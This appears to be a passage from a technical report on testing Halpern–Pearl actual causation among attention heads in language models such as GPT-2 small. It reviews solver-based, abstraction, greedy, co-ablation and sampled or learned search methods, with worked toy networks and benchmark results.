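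An exhaustive check is feasible for a small group of heads. Each of the three name movers and their eight backups can be left free, held at its actual value or replaced, which gives 3¹¹ = 177,147 settings. Running them all would take about three minutes per prompt. Every formula in AC2 is about one of these settings, so the results are enough to determine what counts as a cause under all three definitions. These conclusions apply only to a causal model with these eleven heads as its variables, and adding another head could change them.

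### Causal trees and why transformers aren't trees

Eiter and Lukasiewicz also identify models in which we can check the original definition in polynomial time. The simplest is a causal tree, where each relevant variable feeds into only one other and all routes lead to the effect. A candidate has a single path to the effect, and we work backwards along it. For each variable on the path, we list the sets of values that would prevent the effect under some setting of the side inputs, provided that the variable's actual value would preserve the effect under the same setting. When we reach the candidate, it is a cause if one of its sets is non-empty and doesn't contain its actual value.

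If each variable has at most a fixed number of values and direct inputs, each step takes a limited amount of work, so the time needed to check a path grows roughly in proportion to its length. Eiter and Lukasiewicz extend the approach to more general graphs that break up into a hierarchy, again with some restrictions.

A transformer is far from a tree. Each head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can take input from all 132 heads in earlier layers. At each of the 11 later attention layers, a signal from a head in layer 0 can skip the layer or pass through any one of its 12 heads, so it has 13¹¹ (about 1.8 trillion) paths to the logits, even if we ignore the MLPs.

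If we treat the whole residual stream after each layer as one variable, the network becomes a simple chain, but each variable then has far too many possible values for the method, which lists sets of values.

### Handing the search to a solver

NP-complete questions are often manageable in practice because modern satisfiability solvers, known as SAT solvers, exclude huge numbers of possibilities at once. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, apply such a solver to the modified definition in acyclic models with binary variables. For each variable V outside the candidate cause, with equation F_V and actual value v, they give the solver the condition

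(V ↔ F_V) ∨ (V = v)

V either follows its equation or keeps its actual value, so the solver chooses which variables to freeze and nobody has to list the possible sets. Ibrahim and colleagues also require the effect to be absent and every event in the candidate cause to be reversed. They prove that in a binary model no member of a cause can keep its actual value in a witness.

For Suzy's throw, the conditions have only one solution, in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, neither rock hits and the bottle stays intact. BH's equation would make BH 1 here, so the solver must have frozen it at 0, which is the witness from the modified definition.

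To check minimality, Ibrahim and colleagues let each member of the candidate cause take either value and examine all solutions. If the effect disappears in a solution where one member keeps its actual value, that member is unnecessary. A brute-force search often failed to finish within five minutes on models with more than 30 variables. The solver took less than 1.5 milliseconds on a 36-variable model of how insiders might steal a security key. On a 4,103-variable model, it took about 4 to 8 seconds, or 15 to 19 when it also had to find the smallest set to freeze.

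But examining all solutions can be slow. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) instead have the solver minimise the number of changed events in the candidate. If the candidate is too large, the answer contains a smaller cause. They tried integer linear programming, which works with linear inequalities, and MaxSAT, which satisfies as many conditions of a formula as possible. Of 224 queries on larger models, the earlier method answered 187 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Both new methods answered all 224, each within about 100 seconds. In extreme cases, they needed less than five seconds where the earlier method took around 113 minutes.

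Ibrahim and Pretschner's program can also search for a cause without being given a candidate. It looks for the cause with the fewest changed and frozen variables in total, and breaks ties in favor of fewer changed variables. For the shattered bottle, it returned Suzy's rock hitting the bottle as the cause, with Billy's hit frozen at 0. The structure of a model affected the search time more than its size did. The search took 63 seconds on a model with 8,207 variables, but 280 seconds on a version of the security model with 5,500 variables and 1,400 seconds on a version with 6,600. It ran out of memory on a version with 7,150.

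The solvers would not easily handle the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, even though these models have far more variables, because the solvers need each equation as a short logical formula. The equation for a head in layer 9 depends on more than a hundred earlier heads, several MLPs and all the weights involved. Heads also aren't binary. We can restrict each head to its clean or its corrupted value, but if we corrupt only some of the heads it reads from, its equation will usually produce a third value. We could write all the network's arithmetic in binary logic, but the resulting formula would be enormous. If we instead treat the network as a black box that we can only run, the solver can't use the structure of the equations to exclude many possibilities at once.

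### Starting with a coarser model

Another strategy is to look for causes in a simplified model and add detail only where necessary. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, use a solver that handles numbers as well as true-or-false variables. Their method relies on AC2 having one part about what is possible and another about what always holds.

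One method searches for a situation with neither the cause nor the effect in a model that contains only some of the system's possible behaviours, so anything it finds there is also possible in the full system. It checks sufficiency in a second model that contains all of the system's behaviours and some extra ones, so whatever always holds there also holds in the system. If either step fails, the method refines the corresponding model and tries again. Any cause it finds is genuine, but it can miss causes.

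Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour tested this on three controllers: a neural network that drives a simulated car up a mountain, a lunar lander controller trained by reinforcement learning, and an autopilot for a simulated F-16. Their method was several orders of magnitude faster than applying the solver to the full model. Their variables are quantities such as the car's position, its speed and the controller's action at each moment, so the method can find the first bad decision a network made but not the neurons responsible for it. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the same strategy to systems with random transitions. Its algorithm merges similar states, looks for a cause, and splits a merged state if it finds none.

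For attention heads, the corresponding approach would treat groups of heads as single variables and split a group only when the result for that group is unclear. It is hard to prove that a coarse model includes every behaviour the sufficiency clause requires. Without that proof, the search is only approximate, like the sampled and learned searches that researchers run on language models.

### Finding the smallest circuit

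Circuit discovery, the search for a set of components that produces a behaviour, faces similar limits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham analyse its complexity in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites that paper in its work on finding circuits with provable guarantees.

A small network shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose all heads are on, and for certain pairs of heads a and b there is a neuron that fires only when both are off:

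V_ab = ReLU(1 − X_a − X_b)
logit difference = 0.5 − (the sum of all V_ab)

The network outputs the right name as long as at least one head in every pair stays on. Deciding whether k heads are enough for this is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete, so finding the smallest circuit is hard even in this simple network.

Finding a circuit from which no more heads can be removed is much easier. We switch heads off one at a time and turn a head back on if the answer changes, which takes one run per head. But the result depends on the order in which we try the heads. Suppose head C forms a pair with each of ten other heads, and the answer changes if both heads in any pair are off. If we try to remove C last, only C stays in the circuit, but if we remove C first, all ten of the others stay.

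AC3 requires only that no smaller subset of the cause also meets the other conditions, so a cause needn't be the smallest one overall. In the network above, removing more heads can never make the right name more likely, so dropping each head from the set in turn and testing the rest is enough to establish minimality. This doesn't hold in GPT-2 small, where corrupting all the heads often does less damage than corrupting only the 26 in the IOI circuit. A set of heads can then pass every test that drops a single head and still contain a much smaller set that meets the conditions, which can be found only by testing smaller subsets.

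## Approximate searches in language models

No one can test every set of heads in a language model, so researchers test a small, carefully chosen selection. Several of their methods look for joint effects that removing heads one at a time would miss, and two of these methods use ideas taken directly from the Halpern–Pearl definitions. Any verdict or calculation for a small network that is given without a source is new to this report.

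### Adding one head at a time

The simplest of these methods is greedy selection, in which we remove heads one after another and never put any back. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied prompts that contain a website's name and IP address, where the model has to copy one of the two. Their greedy search has four steps:

1. Remove each head alone, and keep the 30 heads whose removal most lowers the log probability of the correct answer.
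2. Remove the head with the largest effect.
3. With that head still gone, try each remaining head, and remove the one that causes the largest further drop.
4. Repeat step 3 until a new head adds less than 5% of the first head's effect, or until ten heads are gone.

After the first screening, this takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 runs per prompt. Kadir and colleagues used it to cross-check a list of heads found another way. They note that it can identify a head that one-at-a-time screening misses because another head is redundant with it.

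If the model's answer on a prompt changes during the search, the removed heads together satisfy AC1 and AC2(aᵐ) with nothing frozen, so they contain a cause under the modified definition. When the heads' contributions simply add up, removing the largest first finds a cause with as few heads as possible, but it finds only one. In the earlier network, three heads add 3, 2 and 2 points, and the right name needs 4. The search removes the 3-point head and one of the 2-point heads, which changes the answer, but it does not find that the two 2-point heads also form a cause.

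Greedy selection works badly when components are completely redundant. Suppose A and B both feed a later component, and either can fully activate it alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so neither is likely to be among the first 30. Even if both are, step 2 is no more likely to select them than heads that do nothing.

### Removing the primary heads first

If we already know some primary heads, we can remove those first and see which other heads become important. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a primary set S, such as GPT-2 small's three name movers. For every other head u, we then compute:

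effect with S present = logits of the intact model − logits without u
effect with S removed = logits without S − logits without S and u
score of u = size of the second effect − size of the first

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts and positions. The variance weights each token by its original probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because it doesn't change the model's predictions. The researcher also doesn't need to specify the correct answer. All candidates share two runs and each needs two more, so testing GPT-2's other 141 heads takes 284 runs per prompt.

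The score measures only how much a head's importance grows when S is removed, so a head that matters equally with and without S scores zero, however important it is. Gong and colleagues prove that detecting a backup sometimes requires removing S. A perfectly silent backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone as a head that does nothing, so any score based only on these measurements gives both heads the same value.

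They also prove that the change in a head's effect is the sum of all its interactions with S. If S contains three name movers, these are the head's interactions with each one, with each pair and with all three together. Removing all of S at once gives the sum without computing each interaction separately. But we can't tell from the sum which name movers matter, and positive and negative interactions may cancel.

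In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup from the eight that Wang and colleagues documented ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 66.5% for the best score from the intact model alone and 76.7% for the best score measured only after the name movers were removed. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557, so other heads still appeared among the top-ranked ones. The best intact-model score had an average precision of 0.098.

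To test whether any damaging removal would have revealed the same backups, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads we remove, not just on how much damage we do. Adding the highest-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups also reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

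The evidence for other tasks and models is less direct because it doesn't rest on a documented list of backups. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with repair measured by intervention and found a positive relationship in 11 of 12 cases. On eight other models from six architecture families, circuits completed with their method did better than circuits completed with the same number of random heads, though this is a weak test if most heads contribute nothing to the task.

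A head can have a high score without being a cause. The next table shows three networks in which the rest of the model contributes −1 to the logit difference. For simplicity, each effect in the table is measured by the logit difference.

| Network | Effect of removing B, A present | Effect of removing B, A gone | Growth | Status of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | original and updated: cause; modified: part |
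| A adds 2 and keeps B silent; B adds 2 if A is gone | 0 | 2 | 2 | not a cause |
| A later component adds 2 if A or B is on | 0 | 2 | 2 | original and updated: cause; modified: part |

B gets a score of zero in the first network, where it is a cause or part of one, and a high score in the second, where it is not a cause under any definition. It gets the same high score in the third network, although its causal status there differs from that in the second.

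The scores are better read as indicating which heads to freeze when we test whether S is a cause. In the second network, B was silent in the intact run, so removing B after A sets it to its actual value, and the output flips. This intervention is the witness that makes A a cause under the modified definition. Conditional co-ablation can thus suggest the set W once we have a candidate cause.

Removing a real backup head usually has a different effect from freezing it, because many backups are already partly active. The freezing experiment that Gong and colleagues ran on the eight documented backups is therefore more informative than the ranking for judging actual causation under the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

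### Averaging over frozen sets

We often don't know which heads are primary, and the most important ones may look unimportant because they have backups. Another option is to freeze many different sets at random and average the results. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for causal models in general in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. They measure how often a randomly chosen frozen set reveals a dependence, whereas the modified definition requires that at least one set does.

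To score a variable X, we repeat the following steps many times:

1. Draw a set C of variables to change, which must include X, and a separate set T to freeze.
2. Draw alternative values for the variables in C.
3. Run the model with T frozen and C at its actual values, and check that the effect occurs.
4. Run it again with T frozen and C at the alternative values, and check whether the effect disappears.

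The score is the share of draws that pass both checks, multiplied by the probability that a draw includes X. If the sampling treats all variables alike, this probability doesn't affect how they rank. In a random model, we also draw the chance events and use the same ones for both runs. For a neural network on a fixed prompt, step 3 always succeeds because it changes nothing.

The main example is a bank that checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If we never freeze any variables, her credit gets a higher score than her gender, 0.240 against 0.210. This seems wrong, since the bank probably never looked at her credit. If we sometimes freeze the variable for whether she failed a credit check, her gender scores higher, 0.263 against 0.199.

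The reversal happens for the same reason as with a backup head. If Alice were a man, the bank would probably check her credit, find it bad, and reject her for that instead. Freezing the fact that she didn't fail a credit check prevents this.

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that the averaged test for a set gives a positive result exactly when the set satisfies AC1 and AC2(aᵐ), as long as the sampling can produce every frozen set and every alternative value. With finitely many values, this follows because an average of zeros and ones is positive only if at least one of them is 1.

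One of the theorem's conditions is that no candidate variable is a function of the other candidates. Transformers violate this condition because, on a fixed prompt, the outputs of the earlier heads determine those of the later ones. The condition is meant to ensure that every combination of alternative values is possible. Since we can impose any combination by patching, the simple argument for finitely many values still works for attention heads.

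### What the average leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover minimality, and this has a large effect on the scores of single heads. The table below compares two sampling rules on three earlier networks. Under the first, we change only the candidate and freeze each of the other heads with probability one half. Under the second, we change the candidate and then change, freeze or ignore each of the other heads with equal probability. D is an extra head that has no effect. Each number is the probability that the right name loses.

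| Network | Head | Modified definition | Only the candidate changes | Others may change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A ∨ B | A | part | 0 | 1/3 |
| Y = A ∨ B | D | no | 0 | 1/9 |
| Y = A ∧ B | A | cause | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A ∧ B | D | no | 0 | 5/9 |
| B = ¬P, Y = P ∨ B | P | cause | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B = ¬P, Y = P ∨ B | B | no | 0 | 0 |

If only the candidate head changes, a positive score means the head is a cause by itself under the modified definition. Two duplicate heads both score zero, because each is only part of a cause.

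If other heads may change too, duplicates get a positive score, but so does D, because we sometimes change it together with the heads that matter. D scores higher in the "and" network than either duplicate does in the "or" network, so a fixed threshold can't separate parts of causes from idle heads across networks. Subtracting the average over draws that don't change D corrects for this and gives D a score of zero. But the second rule still gives the duplicate A and the primary head P the same score, although P is a cause by itself and A isn't.

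A cause can also get a score close to zero. Suppose P has eight silent backups, each of which would write the right name if P were gone. To show that P is a cause, we have to freeze all eight. If we freeze each with probability one half, we freeze all eight in about one of 256 draws. With 20 backups, we freeze them all in about one of a million draws, so we would probably miss the cause. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, finding a rare dependence by sampling can take as much computation as an exhaustive search.

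Always freezing every later head would solve the problem with P, but it would fail in other networks. In the earlier ReLU network, for example, freezing either X_1 or X_2 alone reveals the cause, but freezing both hides it.

Urbaniak and colleagues regard the averaging as more than a shortcut. In one of their examples, someone drops a lit match next to a fuel pump and starts a fire. In another, the person drops the match two hundred feet away, but it sets fire to a squirrel's tail and the squirrel runs to the petrol station. If one witness is enough, dropping the match is a cause in both cases, and the test does not distinguish them further. An average can assign the second person less responsibility by giving little weight to improbable circumstances.

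This resembles Halpern and Hitchcock's proposal to grade causes by their most normal witness, except that it counts every witness. It could help with network components whose effects appear only in states that no prompt produces. But someone has to choose the weights, and a uniform distribution over sets, which Urbaniak and colleagues recommend as a default, doesn't favour natural states.

They tested the method on models of stone-throwing for which they knew the right answers. An exhaustive search exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and gave the correct attribution 85% of the time with 89 variables. GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be at the upper end of that range. However, in the stone-throwing models, if freezing some variables reveals a cause, freezing more never hides it, so the researchers could restrict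 the search to small frozen sets without losing much accuracy. Attention heads are not guaranteed to have this property. Exact methods may also improve on plain enumeration. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents an exact algorithm that lists all actual causes in an acyclic model.

### Frozen sets in GPT-2

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues adapt this averaging to language models and call the result the witness-integrated set effect. Let c be the clean prompt, r the corrupted prompt and Y the logit difference. M is a set of heads to patch, and W is a set of later heads to freeze. The effect of one such choice is

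effect(M; W) = Y(c) − Y(c with M←M(r), W←W(c))

M(r) contains the patched heads' values on the corrupted prompt, and W(c) contains the frozen heads' values on the clean prompt. The witness-integrated set effect is the expected value over random choices of M and W:

WISE = E[effect(M; W)]

Each draw is a noising experiment with some heads frozen, so it has the form of AC2(aᵐ), except that we record how far the logit difference falls rather than whether the answer changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define a version for denoising and one that combines noising and denoising.

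They first applied it to the name movers in GPT-2 small, and compared these with their backups:

| Average fall in the logit difference | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| No frozen heads | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over frozen sets | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Without freezing, the backup heads look about five times as important as the name movers they back up. Freezing stops the backups from compensating when we patch the name movers, so the order reverses. We would expect the reversed order from the Halpern–Pearl definitions if this were a case of pure preemption.

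But these results don't show that the name movers caused "Mary" to rank above "John". In the earlier experiments on similar sentences, the average logit difference was between about 2.6 and 3.6, so a fall of 1.16 would usually leave "Mary" ahead. A particular frozen set might produce a larger fall than the average one, and the ranking might flip on a prompt with a small margin. We would have to look at individual runs to find out.

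The formula can reveal the effect of a primary head and its backup in two ways. If both are in M, we patch them together. If the primary head is in M and the backup is in W, we patch the primary head and freeze the backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that these two ways of exposing interactions partly overlap. The difference matters for Halpern–Pearl causes because only freezing distinguishes a primary head from a duplicate.

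### Learning which sets to test

Estimating an average like this by sampling would require many sets for every head, and each set requires another run. For larger models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Every head gets a number that determines how likely we are to select it. All the numbers start at zero, and training repeats these steps:

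1. Add random noise to every head's number, and select the k heads with the highest results. Do this several times to get several sets.
2. For each set, choose none, half or all of the later heads outside it to freeze.
3. Patch each set on a batch of prompt pairs, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the numbers so that sets with large effects become more likely.

Selecting the top k heads is a discrete choice, so it has no useful gradient. The runs use the actual selection, but step 4 uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to it.

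The set size k shrinks during training, by default from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when we patch several heads together. Small sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were only patched alongside them. Training moves to the next size early if the leading heads have stopped changing.

The final ranking is based on the sum of the gradients recorded during training rather than on the learned numbers, because the optimiser moves every number by a similar amount at each step, whether the head's effect is large or small. The method rescales each step's gradients before adding them and limits the influence of unusually large values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these corrections as engineering choices that don't follow from the definition of the witness-integrated set effect.

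Patching every head separately takes one run per head per prompt pair. The number of runs JuntaLearner needs is the product of the number of training steps, sets per step, and prompt pairs per step, which doesn't include the number of heads. Each JuntaLearner run also requires a backward pass, so it takes a few times as much compute as a forward pass alone.

On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, whereas patching every head took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was two to eight times slower than patching every head. A fixed number of training steps also doesn't guarantee a good ranking, since a model with more heads may need more steps before the top-ranked heads stop changing.

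### Results on three models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were the IOI task, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words and keeping track of which object is in which box. They took the highest-ranked heads as a circuit and measured three things:

- **Removal effect:** how far the logit difference falls when we patch the circuit, compared with patching every head.
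- **Faithfulness:** how much of the model's performance remains when we patch everything outside the circuit.
- **Task specificity:** the removal effect on the task, minus the average damage to the other tasks.

Each score is an average over circuits of different sizes, weighted toward the smaller ones. The table shows means over all 15 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
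|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP (estimates from gradients) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The default row is the fairer comparison because it uses one setting per model, whereas the tuned row uses the best of 24 to 76 settings for each combination and each measure. With default settings, JuntaLearner is only 0.01 ahead of separate patching on removal effect and task specificity, and level with it on faithfulness. On GPT-2 small, the two are within a few hundredths of each other almost everywhere. JuntaLearner's default did better than all the other methods on Llama when averaged over tasks, so its advantage may be mainly on larger models.

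Matryoshka Attribution, another method that learns a ranking, patches everything outside the selected set during training. This is close to what faithfulness measures, and the method's lowest faithfulness score across the 15 combinations was better than any other method's lowest score. In the "or" network, patching everything outside {A} leaves the right name ahead, so {A} is enough for a faithful circuit. But we have to patch both A and B to make the right name lose. So the two methods can give different results for redundant heads without either being wrong.

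### Does freezing help?

The default setting for all three models freezes nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of each setting by fitting a statistical model to 572 training configurations. The next table shows each estimated change in score divided by its uncertainty (one posterior standard deviation).

| Change in settings | Model | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Task specificity |
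|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all later heads instead of none | GPT-2 small | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | −1.8 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Train only on single heads instead of shrinking sets | GPT-2 small | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Freezing lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama, though by less than one standard deviation. On Qwen3, it raised task specificity but lowered the other two, with a fairly clear drop in faithfulness. The settings with the best task specificity on Qwen3 involved freezing heads on all five tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several functions, but they didn't test this.

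Training on sets of heads was better than training on single heads in all nine comparisons, though none of the differences exceeds one standard deviation. JuntaLearner freezes nothing in its default form, so any gain it has over single-head methods must come from patching sets of heads.

Patching a set of heads without freezing anything is the but-for test applied to all of them at once, so it doesn't require the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

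That doesn't mean freezing gives the wrong causes, because all three measures let the remaining heads respond freely and so don't test for Halpern–Pearl causes either. For example, if a primary head P has one silent backup B, training with B frozen would correctly rank P first. But patching P alone wouldn't change the answer, so a circuit containing only P would have a removal effect of zero. Once the circuit contains two heads, a ranking with P and B at the top scores better, even though B isn't a cause.

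The measures suit someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because backup components will respond in practice too. To test whether freezing improves explanations, we would need examples with known Halpern–Pearl verdicts. The name movers in GPT-2 come closest, and freezing helps there, but the expected order comes from earlier research on the same circuit.

### From a ranking to a verdict on one prompt

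A ranking discards information that the definitions provide. In the network with 3, 2 and 2 points, each of the three pairs of heads is a cause under the modified definition. Circuits taken from a ranking are nested, so only one has size two, and it can represent only one of these causes. The ranking also doesn't mark where a set stops being minimal.

Averaging over prompts also hides which heads were decisive on a particular prompt. *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* therefore proposes testing each prompt separately. It is part of Mechanistic Validity, a project that specifies tests for claims about network components.

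For each component, we would search for a contingency that reveals a dependence and check that the cause is minimal. We would then count how often each component is an actual cause and group prompts with similar causes. As of May 2026, the program for this test was only a placeholder, and its first run was planned for 40 IOI prompts.

Mechanistic Validity cites the 2005 definition, but its version of AC2 contains only the first half, AC2(a), which even an idle head can satisfy. An implementation would have to add a sufficiency check.

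One way to avoid an exhaustive search, suggested in the specification, is to remove all the other components and restore them gradually until the output depends on the candidate. This works for the earlier network with three equal votes, where the answer depends on A once B is restored and C is still removed.

The same procedure can give a wrong result for a backup's input. In the earlier network with B = H ∧ ¬P and Y = P ∨ B, H isn't a cause under any of the definitions. Suppose we test H by removing P and B and then letting B respond again. B now turns on exactly when H is on, so the answer depends on H, and H appears to be a cause. If we restore P first, the network outputs the right name whether or not H is on, so H doesn't appear to be a cause. We again need the sufficiency clause, which resets B to its actual value of 0, to get a verdict that doesn't depend on the order.

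Rankings could make such checks practical by narrowing the heads to a group small enough to search exhaustively. Searching the ten highest-ranked heads on 40 prompts would take about 40 minutes at a thousand runs per second. But the search could miss a cause if its backup head is not among the ten.
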